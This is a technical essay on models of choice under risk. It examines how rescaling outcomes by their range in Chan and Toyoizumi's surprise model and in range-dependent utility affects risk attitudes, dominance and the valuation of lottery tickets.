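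Under expected utility, power and exponential utility functions each have half of the property. With a power function, multiplying the outcomes multiplies the CE by the same factor, but adding a constant changes the person's caution. For example, with an exponent of 0.5 and undistorted probabilities, a coin toss between $0 and $100 is worth $25, which is $25 below its EV, while one between $100 and $200 is worth about $146, only $4 below its EV. After full rescaling, both are worth $25 less than their EV. With an exponential function, adding a constant to the outcomes adds the same constant to the CE, but multiplying the outcomes does not multiply the CE by the same factor. Only a straight line has both halves of the property, so the only expected utility maximizer with constant risk aversion is risk neutral. A model that fully rescales outcomes and applies a curved utility function to them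 therefore falls outside expected utility theory.

Other models outside the theory have the property without any rescaling. One is the economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory, which replaces probabilities with decision weights but values money along a straight line. Another subtracts a fixed multiple of the standard deviation from the EV. Quiggin and Chambers (2004), in *Invariant risk attitudes*, generalize this second approach to preferences that depend on the mean and an index of riskiness, where the index grows in proportion to the stakes and ignores added constants. The rescaled surprise model fits this description, with an index of

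(EV − L) × [1 − g(D/R^α)].

Subtracting this index from the EV gives the CE. The index can be negative for a long shot, when the person likes the risk.

Safra and Segal also show that constant risk aversion, combined with other assumptions, leads to a form of disappointment aversion theory, in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than the gamble's CE. The CE acts as a reference point, which Safra and Segal derive from the constancy of people's preferences rather than assume.

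Constant risk aversion has an advantage when people dislike small bets. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that, under expected utility, a modest aversion to small favorable bets can imply an absurd aversion to large ones. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2006) strengthens his result. If a risk-averse expected utility maximizer refuses a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 at every wealth level in a $20,000 range, then at the bottom of that range this person must also refuse a coin toss to win $10 million or lose $3,450.

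Safra and Segal extend the argument to many other theories, but they give a version of disappointment aversion to which it does not apply. In their example, a person accepts a coin toss whenever the possible gain is more than twice the possible loss, however large the amounts. The rescaled surprise model has a similar rule, but the gain must be at least about 2.3 times the loss. It therefore predicts that people will refuse to risk $100 to win $110 but will risk $3,450 to win $10 million.

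The same constancy rules out moderation. Suppose a person with sure wealth W can take any multiple m of a bet. Under constant risk aversion, the CE of the final position is

W + m × CE(bet).

If the bet has a positive CE, a larger m is always better, and if it has a negative CE, the best m is zero. Yaari noticed this all-or-nothing behavior, known as plunging, in his dual theory. In *Dual Approaches to the Analysis of Risk Aversion*, Chambers and Quiggin (2007) extend constant absolute and constant relative risk aversion beyond expected utility and find that plunging occurs more generally in risk-averse preferences that combine the two. A fully rescaled model thus cannot describe someone who would take a favorable bet for $100 but refuse the same bet for $100,000.

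### Do people judge outcomes by their range?

Chan and Toyoizumi offer rescaling as a workaround, but Kontek and Lewandowski build it into a theory of how people judge gambles. In *Range-Dependent Utility* (2018), they map each gamble's outcomes to a standard range and apply the same utility function to every gamble. The function is typically S-shaped, convex at the bottom and concave at the top.

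The shape of this curve can replace probability weighting. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the model implies

u(CE/x) = p,

where u is the S-shaped curve, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If the curve reaches a height of only 0.1 when CE/x is 0.18, a one-in-ten chance is worth 18% of the prize. Near the top, the curve makes a 90% chance worth less than 90% of the prize. For single-prize gambles, this is equivalent to prospect theory with a straight value function and a weighting function that is the inverse of u. The two models can differ when a gamble has three or more outcomes.

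Kontek (2018), in *Boundary effects in the Marschak-Machina triangle*, tested gambles of this kind. In an online experiment, 237 economics students in Warsaw gave CEs for gambles with outcomes of 0, 150 and 300 złoty, and for others with outcomes of 0, 450 and 900 złoty. In many of the gambles, one outcome had a chance of only 1% or 5%. On average, a small chance of a new highest outcome raised the CE sharply, and a small chance of a new lowest outcome lowered it sharply. A small chance of a new middle outcome, which leaves the range unchanged, had no comparable effect.

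The rescaled surprise model behaves similarly. It values a coin toss between 0 and 150 złoty at 45 złoty. Moving one percentage point of probability from 150 to 300 raises the EV by only 1.5 złoty, but the CE rises from 45 to 63 because the range doubles and the possible disappointment becomes smaller relative to it. For a coin toss between 150 and 300, moving one point from 150 to 0 lowers the CE from 195 to 181. For a coin toss between 0 and 300, taking half a percentage point from each outcome to give 150 a 1% chance changes the CE by less than half a złoty.

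Kontek also fitted six models to the average CEs. The two that fitted best were Kontek and Lewandowski's model and prospective reference theory, in which people treat stated probabilities as imperfect information. The 1992 version of prospect theory came fourth. Prospective reference theory doesn't use the range, so the overall fit is weaker evidence for rescaling than the contrast between adding an extreme outcome and adding a middle one. Individual students' answers were too noisy to show the pattern clearly. The experiment also included no chances between 0 and 1%, so Kontek could not distinguish a true jump from a very steep rise.

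## What full rescaling costs

Full rescaling removes the magnitude effect, and Chan and Toyoizumi consider the appetite for long shots that remains unrealistically weak.

The resulting error depends on the range of stakes. A rescaled model that matches Lefebvre and colleagues' average for a 10% chance of €10 overvalues the same chance of €100 by 73%. Over a narrow range, the error can be minor, as in the 2021 experiment by Khaw and colleagues, where choices barely depended on the absolute amounts. Full rescaling may therefore be acceptable for predicting choices between similar sums, but not for a model meant to cover both very small and very large ones.

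With the usual parameters, the rescaled surprise model also produces too low a ratio. Its ratio for a single prize peaks at about 1.05, when the chance of winning is around 6%, whereas Lefebvre and colleagues found a ratio of 1.66 for a 10% chance of €10. Raising k₁ to about 40 reproduces their ratio, but it also makes a 10% chance of $1 worth 17 cents and a 14% chance only 14 cents, because the bonus for pleasant surprise shrinks faster than the chance of winning grows.

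### A negligible chance changes the value

Suppose someone adds a one-in-a-billion chance of $1,000 to a gamble with an even chance of winning $1 or nothing, taking the extra probability from the chance of winning nothing. This raises the expected value by one ten-thousandth of a cent, but in the rescaled surprise model it raises the certainty equivalent from 30 cents to 50 cents.

Chan and Toyoizumi did not publish this example, but it follows from the rescaled formula:

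CE = L + (EV − L) × g(D/R^α).

For the original gamble, L is 0, R is 1 and D is −0.330, so g is 0.602 and the CE is 0.301. The new prize raises R to 1,000. D barely changes, but R^α is now about 63,000, so D/R^α is about −0.000005 and g is 0.99999. The CE is therefore almost exactly the EV of 0.50. Next to a possible $1,000, the difference between $0 and $1 is too small to cause noticeable disappointment.

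As the probability of the new prize approaches zero, the range stays at $1,000 and the CE stays near 50 cents. When the probability reaches zero, the range shrinks to $1 and the CE drops to 30 cents. The value of the gamble is therefore discontinuous in the probabilities.

There is some evidence that people's valuations jump too. Chen, Golman and Somerville (2024), in *Menu-dependent risk attitudes*, cite several studies in which preferences changed abruptly when a small probability fell to zero. Kontek also found that valuations rose sharply when a new highest outcome became possible. His payment rule gave students little reason to report their true values, since only four of the 237 could earn anything from their answers, and the two who named the lowest CEs received the amounts they had named. That may have affected the level of the answers, but it doesn't obviously explain why they rose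 sharply at the edge of the range.

The experiment's smallest chance, 1%, is too large to test the model's most extreme prediction. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of 300 złoty to a coin toss between 0 and 150 złoty raises the model's CE from 45 to about 62 złoty, nearly as much as adding a 1% chance does. People who respond strongly to a 1% chance might ignore a one-in-a-billion chance.

A modeler could leave very unlikely outcomes out of the range, but the value would then jump at the chosen cutoff probability. A cutoff of one in a million would also exclude the jackpots of most large lotteries.

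### Better gambles with lower values

One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount. Shifting probability from winning nothing to winning $1,000 always produces a gamble that dominates the original. A model violates dominance if it assigns the better gamble a lower value.

The rescaled surprise model does this with a 5% chance of $1. On its own, the gamble has a D of 0.0224, so g is 1.045 and the CE is 5.22 cents. Adding the one-in-a-billion chance of $1,000 lowers g to almost exactly 1 and the CE to 5.00 cents, so the person would pay about a fifth of a cent to remove the added chance.

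The error is larger when the extreme outcome is a loss. The table gives the certainty equivalents for both gambles, again calculated from the formula with the usual parameters.

| Gamble | On its own | With a one-in-a-billion chance of winning $1,000 | With a one-in-a-billion risk of losing $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $1 | 30.1 cents | 50.0 cents | 49.0 cents |
| 5% chance of $1 | 5.22 cents | 5.00 cents | 5.07 cents |

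Adding a tiny risk of losing $1,000 makes the coin toss worse, yet raises its value in the model by 19 cents. Any remote extreme outcome, good or bad, makes the person almost risk neutral about the rest of the gamble, so the gamble's value moves toward its EV. With k₁ at 40, the value of the 5% chance would drop from 9.5 cents to 5, so a realistic taste for long shots makes this violation much worse.

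One defense is that people violate dominance too. Kontek and Birnbaum's *The impact of middle outcomes on lottery valuations* (2019) reports two experiments in which people valued some gambles with three equally likely outcomes above strictly better gambles with two outcomes. Honda and Sun's *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2024) mentions a budget experiment by Dembo and colleagues in which most participants' departures from expected utility had more to do with inconsistent rankings and violations of dominance than with the axiom that economists usually blame. These results show that a descriptive model need not respect dominance everywhere, but not that people value a coin toss more when it comes with a small risk of disaster.

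Another defense is that people notice when one option is clearly better and discard the worse one before evaluating either. The 1979 version of prospect theory includes such a step, and Chen and colleagues make the same assumption. This would correct a direct choice between the two 5% gambles but leave people with circular preferences. They would choose the plain 5% gamble over a sure 5.1 cents, the sure 5.1 cents over the improved gamble, and the improved gamble over the plain one. The step also can't correct the prices people set for each gamble separately.

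### Whose range counts

So far, each gamble has had its own range. A person who compares several options might instead judge every outcome against the lowest and highest amounts across all of them. Chan and Toyoizumi's example contains only one gamble, so it doesn't show which range the modeler should use, and the choice of range can reverse a preference.

Suppose a person can have $35 for certain or toss a coin for $100. The range is $0 to $100 whether each gamble has its own range or the options share one. Under the rescaled surprise model, the toss is worth $30.12, so the person takes the $35. Now add a third option, a 1% chance of $1,000, which is worth about $10, so the person wouldn't pick it. If each gamble keeps its own range, the person still takes the $35. But if all three options share a range of $0 to $1,000, the value of the coin toss rises to $49.18, and the person chooses it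 instead.

One advantage of a shared range is that the extra prize no longer changes the rescaling of only one gamble. When a person compares a 5% chance of $1 with the same gamble plus a tiny chance of $1,000, both now have a range of $1,000, so the better gamble gets the higher value.

Even so, the surprise model can violate dominance when the range doesn't change. A gamble with a 30% chance of nothing, a 60% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $67 has a CE of $38.44. Raising the $67 to $75 lowers the CE to $38.40, because the higher EV makes winning nothing more disappointing. The drop is small, but it comes from the surprise formula itself, so no choice of range will remove it.

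Chen and colleagues tested whether the range of prizes on offer affects risk taking. Participants could choose a safe option, a moderately risky gamble or a very risky gamble with poor expected value, and the researchers varied the very risky gamble's prize. Several theories predict that a larger top prize draws attention to potential winnings and so makes the moderate gamble more popular. The researchers preregistered their hypothesis and had enough participants to detect a meaningful effect, but they found none. This result counts against rescaling outcomes by a range shared across options, at least in simple choices.

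Stewart, Chater and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, the available options strongly affected the CEs people reported and the gambles they chose. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile with any single rule about range. People may judge a gamble against everything they have seen recently. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who has just seen a wide range of prizes may not adjust fully when the next range is narrower, and they cite evidence of such carryover in choices without risk. If the same happens with gambles, an experiment that shows each participant many gambles may measure the effect of the whole session's range, whatever range the modeler assumes.

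### One curve for every range

Lewandowski (2023) traces range-dependent utility to the psychologist Allen Parducci, who proposed that people judge a stimulus by its position between the smallest and largest stimuli around it. For example, on a tropical island where the temperature stays between 27 and 32 degrees Celsius, residents might complain of the cold below 28 degrees and of the heat above 30.

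In its general form, the theory in *Range-Dependent Utility* allows a different utility curve for each range of outcomes. The version meant for prediction uses a single increasing curve u for all of them. If a gamble has outcomes xᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, its CE solves

u((CE − L)/R) = Σ pᵢ u((xᵢ − L)/R).

The theory doesn't weight probabilities, so a person choosing among gambles with the same lowest and highest outcomes maximizes expected utility. They can rank all these gambles consistently, small changes in probability cause only small changes in value, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which of the two they prefer. The last requirement is the independence axiom, which the theory drops for gambles with different ranges. Using one curve for all ranges also requires constant risk aversion.

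Tversky and Kahneman's median CEs show what such a curve might look like. Because u(CE/x) = p for a single prize, their medians for a $50 prize give u(0.18) = 0.1, u(0.42) = 0.5 and u(0.74) = 0.9. A curve through these points has the S shape that Kontek and Lewandowski consider typical.

The medians for a $200 prize give a different curve, which reaches 0.1 at 0.10, 0.5 at 0.38 and 0.9 at 0.66. A single curve can't pass through both sets of points, so it can't capture the magnitude effect in these data. The general theory could use one curve for a $50 range and another for a $200 range, but without a rule connecting them, neither would predict anything about a $1,000 range.

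### When the curve respects dominance

Lewandowski proved that the single-curve model is discontinuous and established necessary and sufficient conditions for it to respect dominance. For a smooth curve, one can derive such conditions by examining what happens when the range widens at either end.

A new highest outcome squeezes the old outcomes towards the bottom of the curve. To respect dominance, the model must not become more cautious about them. A new lowest outcome squeezes the old outcomes towards the top, and the model must not become less cautious about them. Economists measure how cautious a utility curve is at a point y by

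A(y) = −u″(y)/u′(y),

which is positive where the curve is concave and negative where it is convex. Widening the range at the top by a factor of m moves an outcome from y to y/m and divides the caution per dollar by m. The model therefore avoids extra caution only if A(y/m)/m is never above A(y). Multiplying both sides by y shows that y × A(y) must never fall as y rises. The same argument, with distances measured from the top, applies to the lowest outcome. The two conditions are:

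- y × A(y) never falls as y rises from 0 to 1.
- (1 − y) × A(y) never falls as y rises from 0 to 1.

Together, the two conditions are also sufficient. To get from any gamble to one that dominates it, the modeler can first raise the top of the range, then improve the outcomes while the range stays fixed, and finally raise the bottom. The first condition ensures that raising the top doesn't lower the CE, and the second ensures that raising the bottom doesn't. The middle step can't lower it because u is increasing.

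Adding the conditions shows that A can never fall. The curve may therefore be convex and then concave, but not the reverse. It may also be straight or bend in only one direction, as long as it meets both conditions.

The square-root curve fails the second condition. When it is rescaled to the gamble's own range, a coin toss between $100 and $200 is worth $125. Adding a one-in-a-billion risk of getting nothing widens the range to $0–$200 and raises the value to about $146. Any concave power function violates dominance when it is fully rescaled and used with plain probabilities.

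The S-shaped curve u(y) = 3y² − 2y³ meets both conditions. It values an even chance of $1 at 50 cents. Adding the one-in-a-billion chance of winning $1,000 raises this value to 71 cents, while adding the one-in-a-billion risk of losing $1,000 instead lowers it to 29 cents. Both changes are in the right direction but still far too large for such unlikely outcomes, so the model can respect dominance and still be discontinuous.

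According to Lewandowski, the model approaches standard expected utility theory as people consider more possible outcomes and their ranges widen. Someone who considered every remote gain and loss would use roughly the same range for all gambles, so the jumps between gambles would disappear. But they would also no longer judge a $1 gamble on a scale from $0 to $1. The model's distinctive predictions therefore depend on people leaving most remote possibilities out of the range.

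### Range against rank

For gambles with only two outcomes, the single-curve model can match theories that weight probabilities by the rank of outcomes. Lewandowski therefore concludes that data from such gambles support both ideas equally, but this holds only if the rival theory has a linear value function. Prospect theory with a logarithmic value function predicts a magnitude effect, so experiments that vary the stakes can distinguish it from the single-curve model. For gains, the results mostly favor prospect theory.

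Gambles with three or more outcomes are a better test, and in Kontek's experiment the single-curve model fitted them better than prospect theory did. Away from the edges of the range, students also traded off probabilities at a nearly constant rate, as expected utility theory requires and the single-curve model predicts for gambles with the same range. But the stakes only tripled between his two sets of gambles. With a slope of −0.1, tripling the stakes would lower the CE/EV ratio by only about 10%, so a good fit to both sets is weak evidence that the model would fit at much larger stakes.

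Honda and Sun cite an experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger in which the weight people gave an outcome hardly changed when its rank did. This result weakens prospect theory's account of gambles with many outcomes, but it supports any theory that doesn't use rank, including Honda and Sun's.

Prices offer more direct support for range. Lewandowski describes an experiment by Birnbaum and Sutton in which people gave buying and selling prices for coin tosses. He proves that, in a version of prospect theory where the price is the reference point, the two prices have the same sum as the two outcomes. One toss was between $48 and $60 and another between $12 and $96, so the outcomes add up to $108 in both cases. The average prices for the first were $50 and $54, which add up to $104. For the second they were $25 and $50, which add up to only $75.

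Full rescaling predicts that each price lies at a fixed fraction of the distance from the lower outcome to the higher one, though the fraction may differ between buyers and sellers. The table shows the fractions that these averages imply.

| Coin toss | Range | Buying price | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 or $60 | $12 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| $12 or $96 | $84 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The fractions are nearly the same, although the second range is seven times as wide. This supports full rescaling, though both fractions are slightly lower for the wider range. The gap between buyers and sellers still needs a separate explanation.

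The single-curve model also has only one function to estimate, while prospect theory has two and a reference point. It is simpler partly because it leaves out loss aversion, an omission Lewandowski counts as a disadvantage. He is working with Kontek and Manel Baucells on an extension that treats gains and losses differently.

### Raising only the worst outcome

Honda and Sun describe a preference that could depend on the lowest outcome in the range. One gamble offers a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $200, and the other offers a 10% chance of $150. Both otherwise pay nothing. A person might prefer the first gamble, with its chance of $200, but switch to the second if both gambles otherwise pay $90 instead of nothing. Honda and Sun found reversals of this kind in their experiment.

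Prospect theory can't produce this reversal if people measure outcomes from $0. The 90% chance of the worst outcome has the same weight in both gambles, so it cancels out whether that outcome is $0 or $90. Range-dependent utility can produce it, because raising the worst outcome changes the position of every other outcome in the range.

Whether it predicts the reversal depends on the curve and on whether each gamble has its own range or the two share one. If each has its own range and the curve consists of straight lines through Tversky and Kahneman's points for $50, the first gamble is worth $28.80 and the second $27. After the change, they are worth $100.40 and $100.80, so the preference reverses. With separate ranges and the smooth curve 3y² − 2y³, the person prefers the first gamble both times. If the gambles share a range, no S-shaped curve can produce the reversal. At $150, the curve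 would have to lie below the straight line joining its points at $100 and $200 before the change, and above that line afterwards. A curve that is first convex and then concave can't do both at the positions these outcomes take in the range.

The rescaled surprise model predicts the opposite of the observed preferences. When each gamble is rescaled by its own range, the model values the first gamble at $15.42 and the second at $15.50. After the change, the values are $96.24 and $96.20. These differences are small enough that random error could hide them, but the model does not predict the reversal seen in the experiment.

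Honda and Sun explain the reversal using a threshold for disappointing outcomes rather than the range. In their theory, a person's utility curve depends on how likely disappointing outcomes are. When a gamble will probably pay nothing, the person may take more risks for the chance of a large prize. A guaranteed $90 may remove the disappointment and make the person cautious. Honda and Sun also cite evidence that people particularly dislike receiving nothing. Full rescaling can't represent this dislike, because it maps every gamble's worst outcome to 0, whether that outcome is nothing or $90.

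Raising only the worst outcome therefore tests particular models, and if their predictions failed, that would not rule out full rescaling in general. A direct test would add $90 to every outcome of both gambles. Any fully rescaled model that uses either a separate range for each gamble or one range for both predicts that the preference will stay the same.

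## Rescaling outcomes only in part

In the surprise model, a one-in-100 chance of $100 is worth $26 without rescaling and $1.02 with full rescaling. Chan and Toyoizumi expect realistic values to lie in between, so they suggest shrinking the outcomes less than full rescaling does. Partial rescaling still maps the lowest outcome to 0, but it maps the highest to a number f between 1 and the highest outcome. The modeler computes the utility on this scale and converts it back to money.

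For a single prize x with probability p, the conversion cancels out everywhere except in the anticipated surprise. The certainty equivalent (CE) is

CE = EV × g(f^α × s(p)),

where s(p) is the anticipated surprise for a prize of 1. Setting f to 1 gives full rescaling, and setting it to x gives the original model. The choice of f therefore determines how strongly the model responds to stakes. Chan and Toyoizumi offer no general formula for it, only one worked example.

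### The published example

The example uses their series of gambles, each with a probability p of winning 1/p and so an expected value (EV) of 1. They multiply each prize by p^(1/α), which is p^0.625 when α is 1.6. A one-in-100 chance of 100 becomes a one-in-100 chance of about 5.6.

Their appendix appears to contain two misprints. It gives the zero outcome a probability of 0.5, but this should be 1 − p for the probabilities to add up to 1. It also gives the scaled prize as p^(1−1/α), but this should be p^(1/α−1), the product of 1/p and p^(1/α). With the printed exponent, the prize of 100 would shrink to 0.18, which is smaller than it would be under full rescaling, and the person would value the gamble at only 0.1% above its EV.

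The table uses the corrected exponent, the corrected formula for pleasant surprise, and the usual parameters.

| Gamble | CE without rescaling | CE with partial rescaling | CE with full rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 chance of $2 | $0.33 | $0.50 | $0.60 |
| 1 in 10 chance of $10 | $2.33 | $1.13 | $1.03 |
| 1 in 100 chance of $100 | $26 | $1.25 | $1.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000 | $121 | $1.12 | $1.002 |
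| 1 in 300 million chance of $300 million | $244,000 | $1.0008 | $1.00 |

Partial rescaling removes the enormous values at long odds but keeps some taste for risk. Chan and Toyoizumi report that it raises utility by 30% to 40% at small probabilities, which they consider realistic given how much real lotteries withhold from payouts. The recomputed premium over EV is somewhat lower, at 25% when the chance of winning is 1% and a peak of about 29% when it is around 3%.

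The premium also shrinks at longer odds, to 12% at one in 1,000 and less than 0.1% at one in 300 million. For small p, the anticipated surprise in this example is roughly p^(2−α), or p^0.4, so it approaches zero as p does. Raising k₁ from 2 to about 2.4 would lift the peak to 35%, but the premium at one in 300 million would still be about 0.1%.

### The same odds with a larger prize

In the example, the prize rises from $100 to $1,000, the probability of winning falls by a factor of ten, and the premium falls from 25% to 12%. The lower premium could reflect either the caution that people show at higher stakes or the lower probability. To isolate the effect of the stakes, the modeler has to hold p at 0.01 and change only the prize.

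There are two ways to extend the example to other prizes. The multiplier can stay at p^0.625, as Chan and Toyoizumi wrote it, or it can depend on the prize, since their main text describes f as a function of the lowest and highest outcomes. In the example the prize equals 1/p, so multiplying by p^0.625 is the same as dividing by x^0.625. The two versions agree for a one-in-100 chance of $100 and differ for every other prize at those odds. The table gives the ratio of CE to EV for a one-in-100 chance.

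| Prize | Multiplier set by the odds | Multiplier set by the prize |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| $100 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| $1,000 | 11 | 2.0 |
| $10,000 | 401 | 5.0 |

When the odds set the multiplier, the premium rises from 25% at $100 to about 1,000% at $1,000. At $10,000, the person would pay about four times the prize for a one-in-100 chance of winning it. This happens because the multiplier is constant at fixed odds, so it works like dividing every outcome by a fixed amount and does not reduce the model's sensitivity to stakes.

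Setting the multiplier by the prize is much better, but the ratio still rises with the stakes, whereas it falls in experiments such as the one by Lefebvre and colleagues.

### Choosing how much to shrink

One can ask whether a different amount of shrinking would do better. Chan and Toyoizumi leave a fuller analysis for later work, but a simple family of rules, which they did not study, covers the main possibilities. Suppose the modeler divides every outcome by the top prize raised to a power t. A prize of x then becomes x^(1−t), and the anticipated surprise is

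D = x^(α(1−t)) × s(p).

There is no rescaling when t is 0 and full rescaling when t is 1. The published example corresponds to t = 1/α = 0.625. The next table gives the CE/EV ratio for several values of t, with money in dollars.

| t | 10% chance of $10 | 10% chance of $1,000 | Even chance of $10 | Even chance of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 2,100 | 0.04 | 0.00002 |
| 0.625 | 1.13 | 3.10 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
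| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.004 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

When t is below 1, larger stakes strengthen whatever attitude the person already has. As the prize grows, the ratio falls for chances above about 14%, as it should, because they produce negative surprise, but it rises for smaller chances, which produce positive surprise. When t is above 1, larger stakes weaken the existing attitude. The ratio for a long shot then falls, but the person becomes less cautious about coin tosses as stakes grow, contrary to what Scholten and Read found. A t above 1 also lies outside Chan and Toyoizumi's proposal, because it turns every prize above $1 into a scaled prize below 1.

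No other formula for f that uses only the outcomes avoids this conflict. For the ratio to fall at long odds, f would have to shrink as the prize grows, and for it to fall at even odds, f would have to grow. A modeler could let f also depend on the probability, so that it shrinks at long odds and grows at even odds. Even then, no preference would reverse, because dividing outcomes by a positive number never changes the sign of the surprise. With t above 1, the ratio for a long shot falls towards 1 but never below it.

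Within these limits, some values of t are clearly better than others. In the original model, raising the prize can lower the value of a coin toss. This can't happen if α(1 − t) is at most 1, that is, if t is at least 0.375. With t at 0.625, the value always rises with the prize, but far too slowly. A toss for $100 is worth $4.36 and one for $1,000 about $12.

A t of 0.95 gives believable values for coin tosses. The ratio falls from 0.60 for a $1 prize to 0.38 for a $100,000 prize, a gradual decline like those in some of the experiments. But the person then has almost no appetite for long shots, valuing a one-in-100 chance of $1 million at less than 5% above its EV.

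The premium in the fixed-EV series would fade at the longest odds unless t were 0.375 or lower. At exactly 0.375, the premium approaches k₁, so setting k₁ to 0.35 would give a steady 35% premium for very unlikely prizes. With the same t and money in dollars, however, the person would never pay more than about 76 cents for a coin toss, whatever the prize.

### Losses and remote outcomes

The rule extends to losses if the modeler first subtracts the lowest outcome and then divides by the range raised to the power t. Full rescaling gave reasonable answers here, but partial rescaling gives unreasonable ones. With t = 0.625, a person would pay $48 to avoid a 1% risk of losing $100, compared with $6.41 under full rescaling. They would pay $94 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose $100, compared with about $40 under full rescaling.

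This again happens because disappointment grows with the stakes. As the range widens, g approaches zero and the CE falls towards the worst outcome. To insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000, the person would pay $787, about three times the highest amount that Scholten and Read calculated.

Partial rescaling also shares full rescaling's sensitivity to very unlikely outcomes. With t at 0.625, an even chance of $1 is worth 30 cents. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of $1,000 still raises that value to almost 50 cents, because the range becomes $1,000 and the modeler divides the $1 prize by about 75.

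### One dollar or one cent

If t is not 1, the surprise model again depends on the unit of money. Changing dollars to cents multiplies the scaled outcomes by 100^(1−t) and the surprise by 100^(α(1−t)), which is about 16 when t is 0.625. A one-in-100 chance of $100 is worth $1.25 if the modeler enters the prize in dollars and $5 if in cents.

The condition that f must exceed 1 has the same problem. For a 50-cent prize, no number is both above 1 and below the prize in dollars (0.5), but many numbers are both above 1 and below the prize in cents (50).

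The remedy is to choose a reference amount of money, m, and make the scaled top prize (x/m)^(1−t). The published example in effect sets m to one unit of whatever currency the modeler uses. The modeler could instead estimate m from data, like the parameter c of a logarithmic value function. Changing m changes the stakes at which the distortions appear but not their direction, so the premium for a long shot still rises with the prize whenever t is below 1.

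### Bending the outcomes before dividing

The rules so far divide the outcomes and then apply a curve. *Range-Dependent Utility* uses this order too. If the division is complete, the curve receives the same numbers at every stake, so its shape can't produce a magnitude effect.

Kontek (2011), in *On Mental Transformations*, reverses the order after meeting this difficulty. For a single prize, his basic model has the same form as range-dependent utility, u(CE/x) = p, with an S-shaped curve u. He divides by the prize on the grounds that people focus their attention on the prize in front of them, so $10 matters when they are shopping but hardly matters when they are buying a house. A referee objected that the model makes CE/x the same at every stake. The referee's example was somebody who might be indifferent between $40 and an even chance of $100 but would definitely prefer $40 million to an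 even chance of $100 million.

Kontek answered by converting the amounts with a logarithmic function v before dividing:

u(v(CE)/v(x)) = p.

A sum's position within the range now depends on the stakes. With v(x) = log(1 + cx)/c and c at 0.001 per dollar, $40 has 41% of the value of $100, but $40 million has 92% of the value of $100 million. The sure $40 million is therefore nearly as good as the full prize, and the person takes it. If the modeler divided each sum by the top prize before taking the logarithm, both sums would be at 40% when the logarithm was applied.

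For a single prize, Kontek's revised model is equivalent to prospect theory. Let q be the position at which the S-shaped curve reaches height p. The equation then becomes v(CE) = q × v(x), with q as the decision weight. The logarithm accounts for the effect of the stakes, and the S-shaped curve accounts for the effect of the odds.

The model therefore also has the logarithm's weakness at very large stakes. If c is 0.001 and the person is indifferent between $40 and the toss for $100, they would accept about $113,000 in place of the toss for $100 million. Kontek did not estimate c. The largest prize in his data, which came from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, was $400, and he thought a straight line was adequate for such small sums.

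Dividing after the logarithm matters only because the surprise model then applies another nonlinear function to the differences between outcomes. In ordinary expected utility theory, subtracting one constant from all utilities and dividing them by another changes nothing, because both steps cancel when the modeler converts the result back to money. In the surprise model, the second nonlinear function would keep them from cancelling.

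This suggests a fix that neither Kontek nor Chan and Toyoizumi tried. The modeler converts each outcome with the logarithm, fully rescales the converted values, applies the surprise formula, scales the result back, and undoes the logarithm. With c set to 0.001 per dollar and the usual parameters, this gives the following CE/EV ratios.

| Prize | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
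| $1,000 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| $100,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The ratio now falls as the stakes rise at both probabilities, and the person goes from slightly risk seeking to risk averse on the one-in-ten gamble when the prize passes about $75. No value of t could produce either effect. Only c has a unit, and the modeler can convert it from dollars to cents in the usual way.

Partial rescaling leaves much of the problem unsolved. The taste for long shots is still too weak, with a 10% chance valued at no more than 3% above EV. The ratios at $100,000 are much too low, and a coin toss is unattractive even for pennies. Adding a remote chance of a large prize still widens the range and makes the gamble's value jump. Gambles with losses would need a second logarithmic curve, since log(1 + cx) is undefined for large negative amounts.

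A model can also keep the magnitude effect by not dividing by the range. Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, assume that a person imagines only a few outcomes, imagines extreme ones too often, and estimates expected utility from this sample with a correction for the oversampling. They use the logarithm with the values of c that Scholten and Read estimated, 0.032 for gains and 0.0031 for losses. With only two imagined outcomes, their simulations reproduce both Markowitz's reversals and the usual pattern of attitudes across probabilities.

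Nobandegani and colleagues call their curve a normalized logarithm, where "normalized" means divided by c, which does not depend on the gamble's range. In the 2017 version of an earlier sampling model by Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, utility is the outcome divided by the range, plus random noise of a fixed size. Multiplying all the outcomes by 1,000 leaves that utility unchanged, so the size of the stakes has no effect, as under full rescaling.

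In Nobandegani and colleagues' simulations, the earlier model still failed to reproduce the reversals after this utility was replaced with the logarithm. In their own model, how often people imagine each outcome also depends on the absolute size of its utility. The model's response to stakes therefore comes partly from this sampling, and a modeler who borrowed only the logarithm might not get the same result.

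## Checking the models against real lottery tickets

Chan and Toyoizumi call a premium of 30% to 40% over expected value (EV) realistic for long shots because taxes and operating costs reduce the payouts of real lotteries by a similar share. Their partial rescaling adds less than 0.1% at the odds of a big jackpot, where most people would expect to find that premium. But a modeler could still use their argument to choose a target premium.

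The premise is about right for American lotteries as a whole. *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, 2023) reports that Americans spent $87 billion on state lottery tickets in 2019. About 60% of this went to prizes, 10% to overhead and 29% to state governments.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a lottery that keeps 40% of sales needs buyers who will pay a premium of much more than 40%. It sells 60 cents of EV for $1, so each ticket costs 1.67 times its EV. If the lottery keeps a share h of sales, then

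price/EV = 1/(1 − h).

A buyer whose certainty equivalent (CE) for a ticket is 1.3 to 1.4 times its expected value (EV) would pay full price only if the lottery kept no more than 23% to 29% of the ticket price. At the average American payout, the CE would have to be at least 67% higher than the EV.

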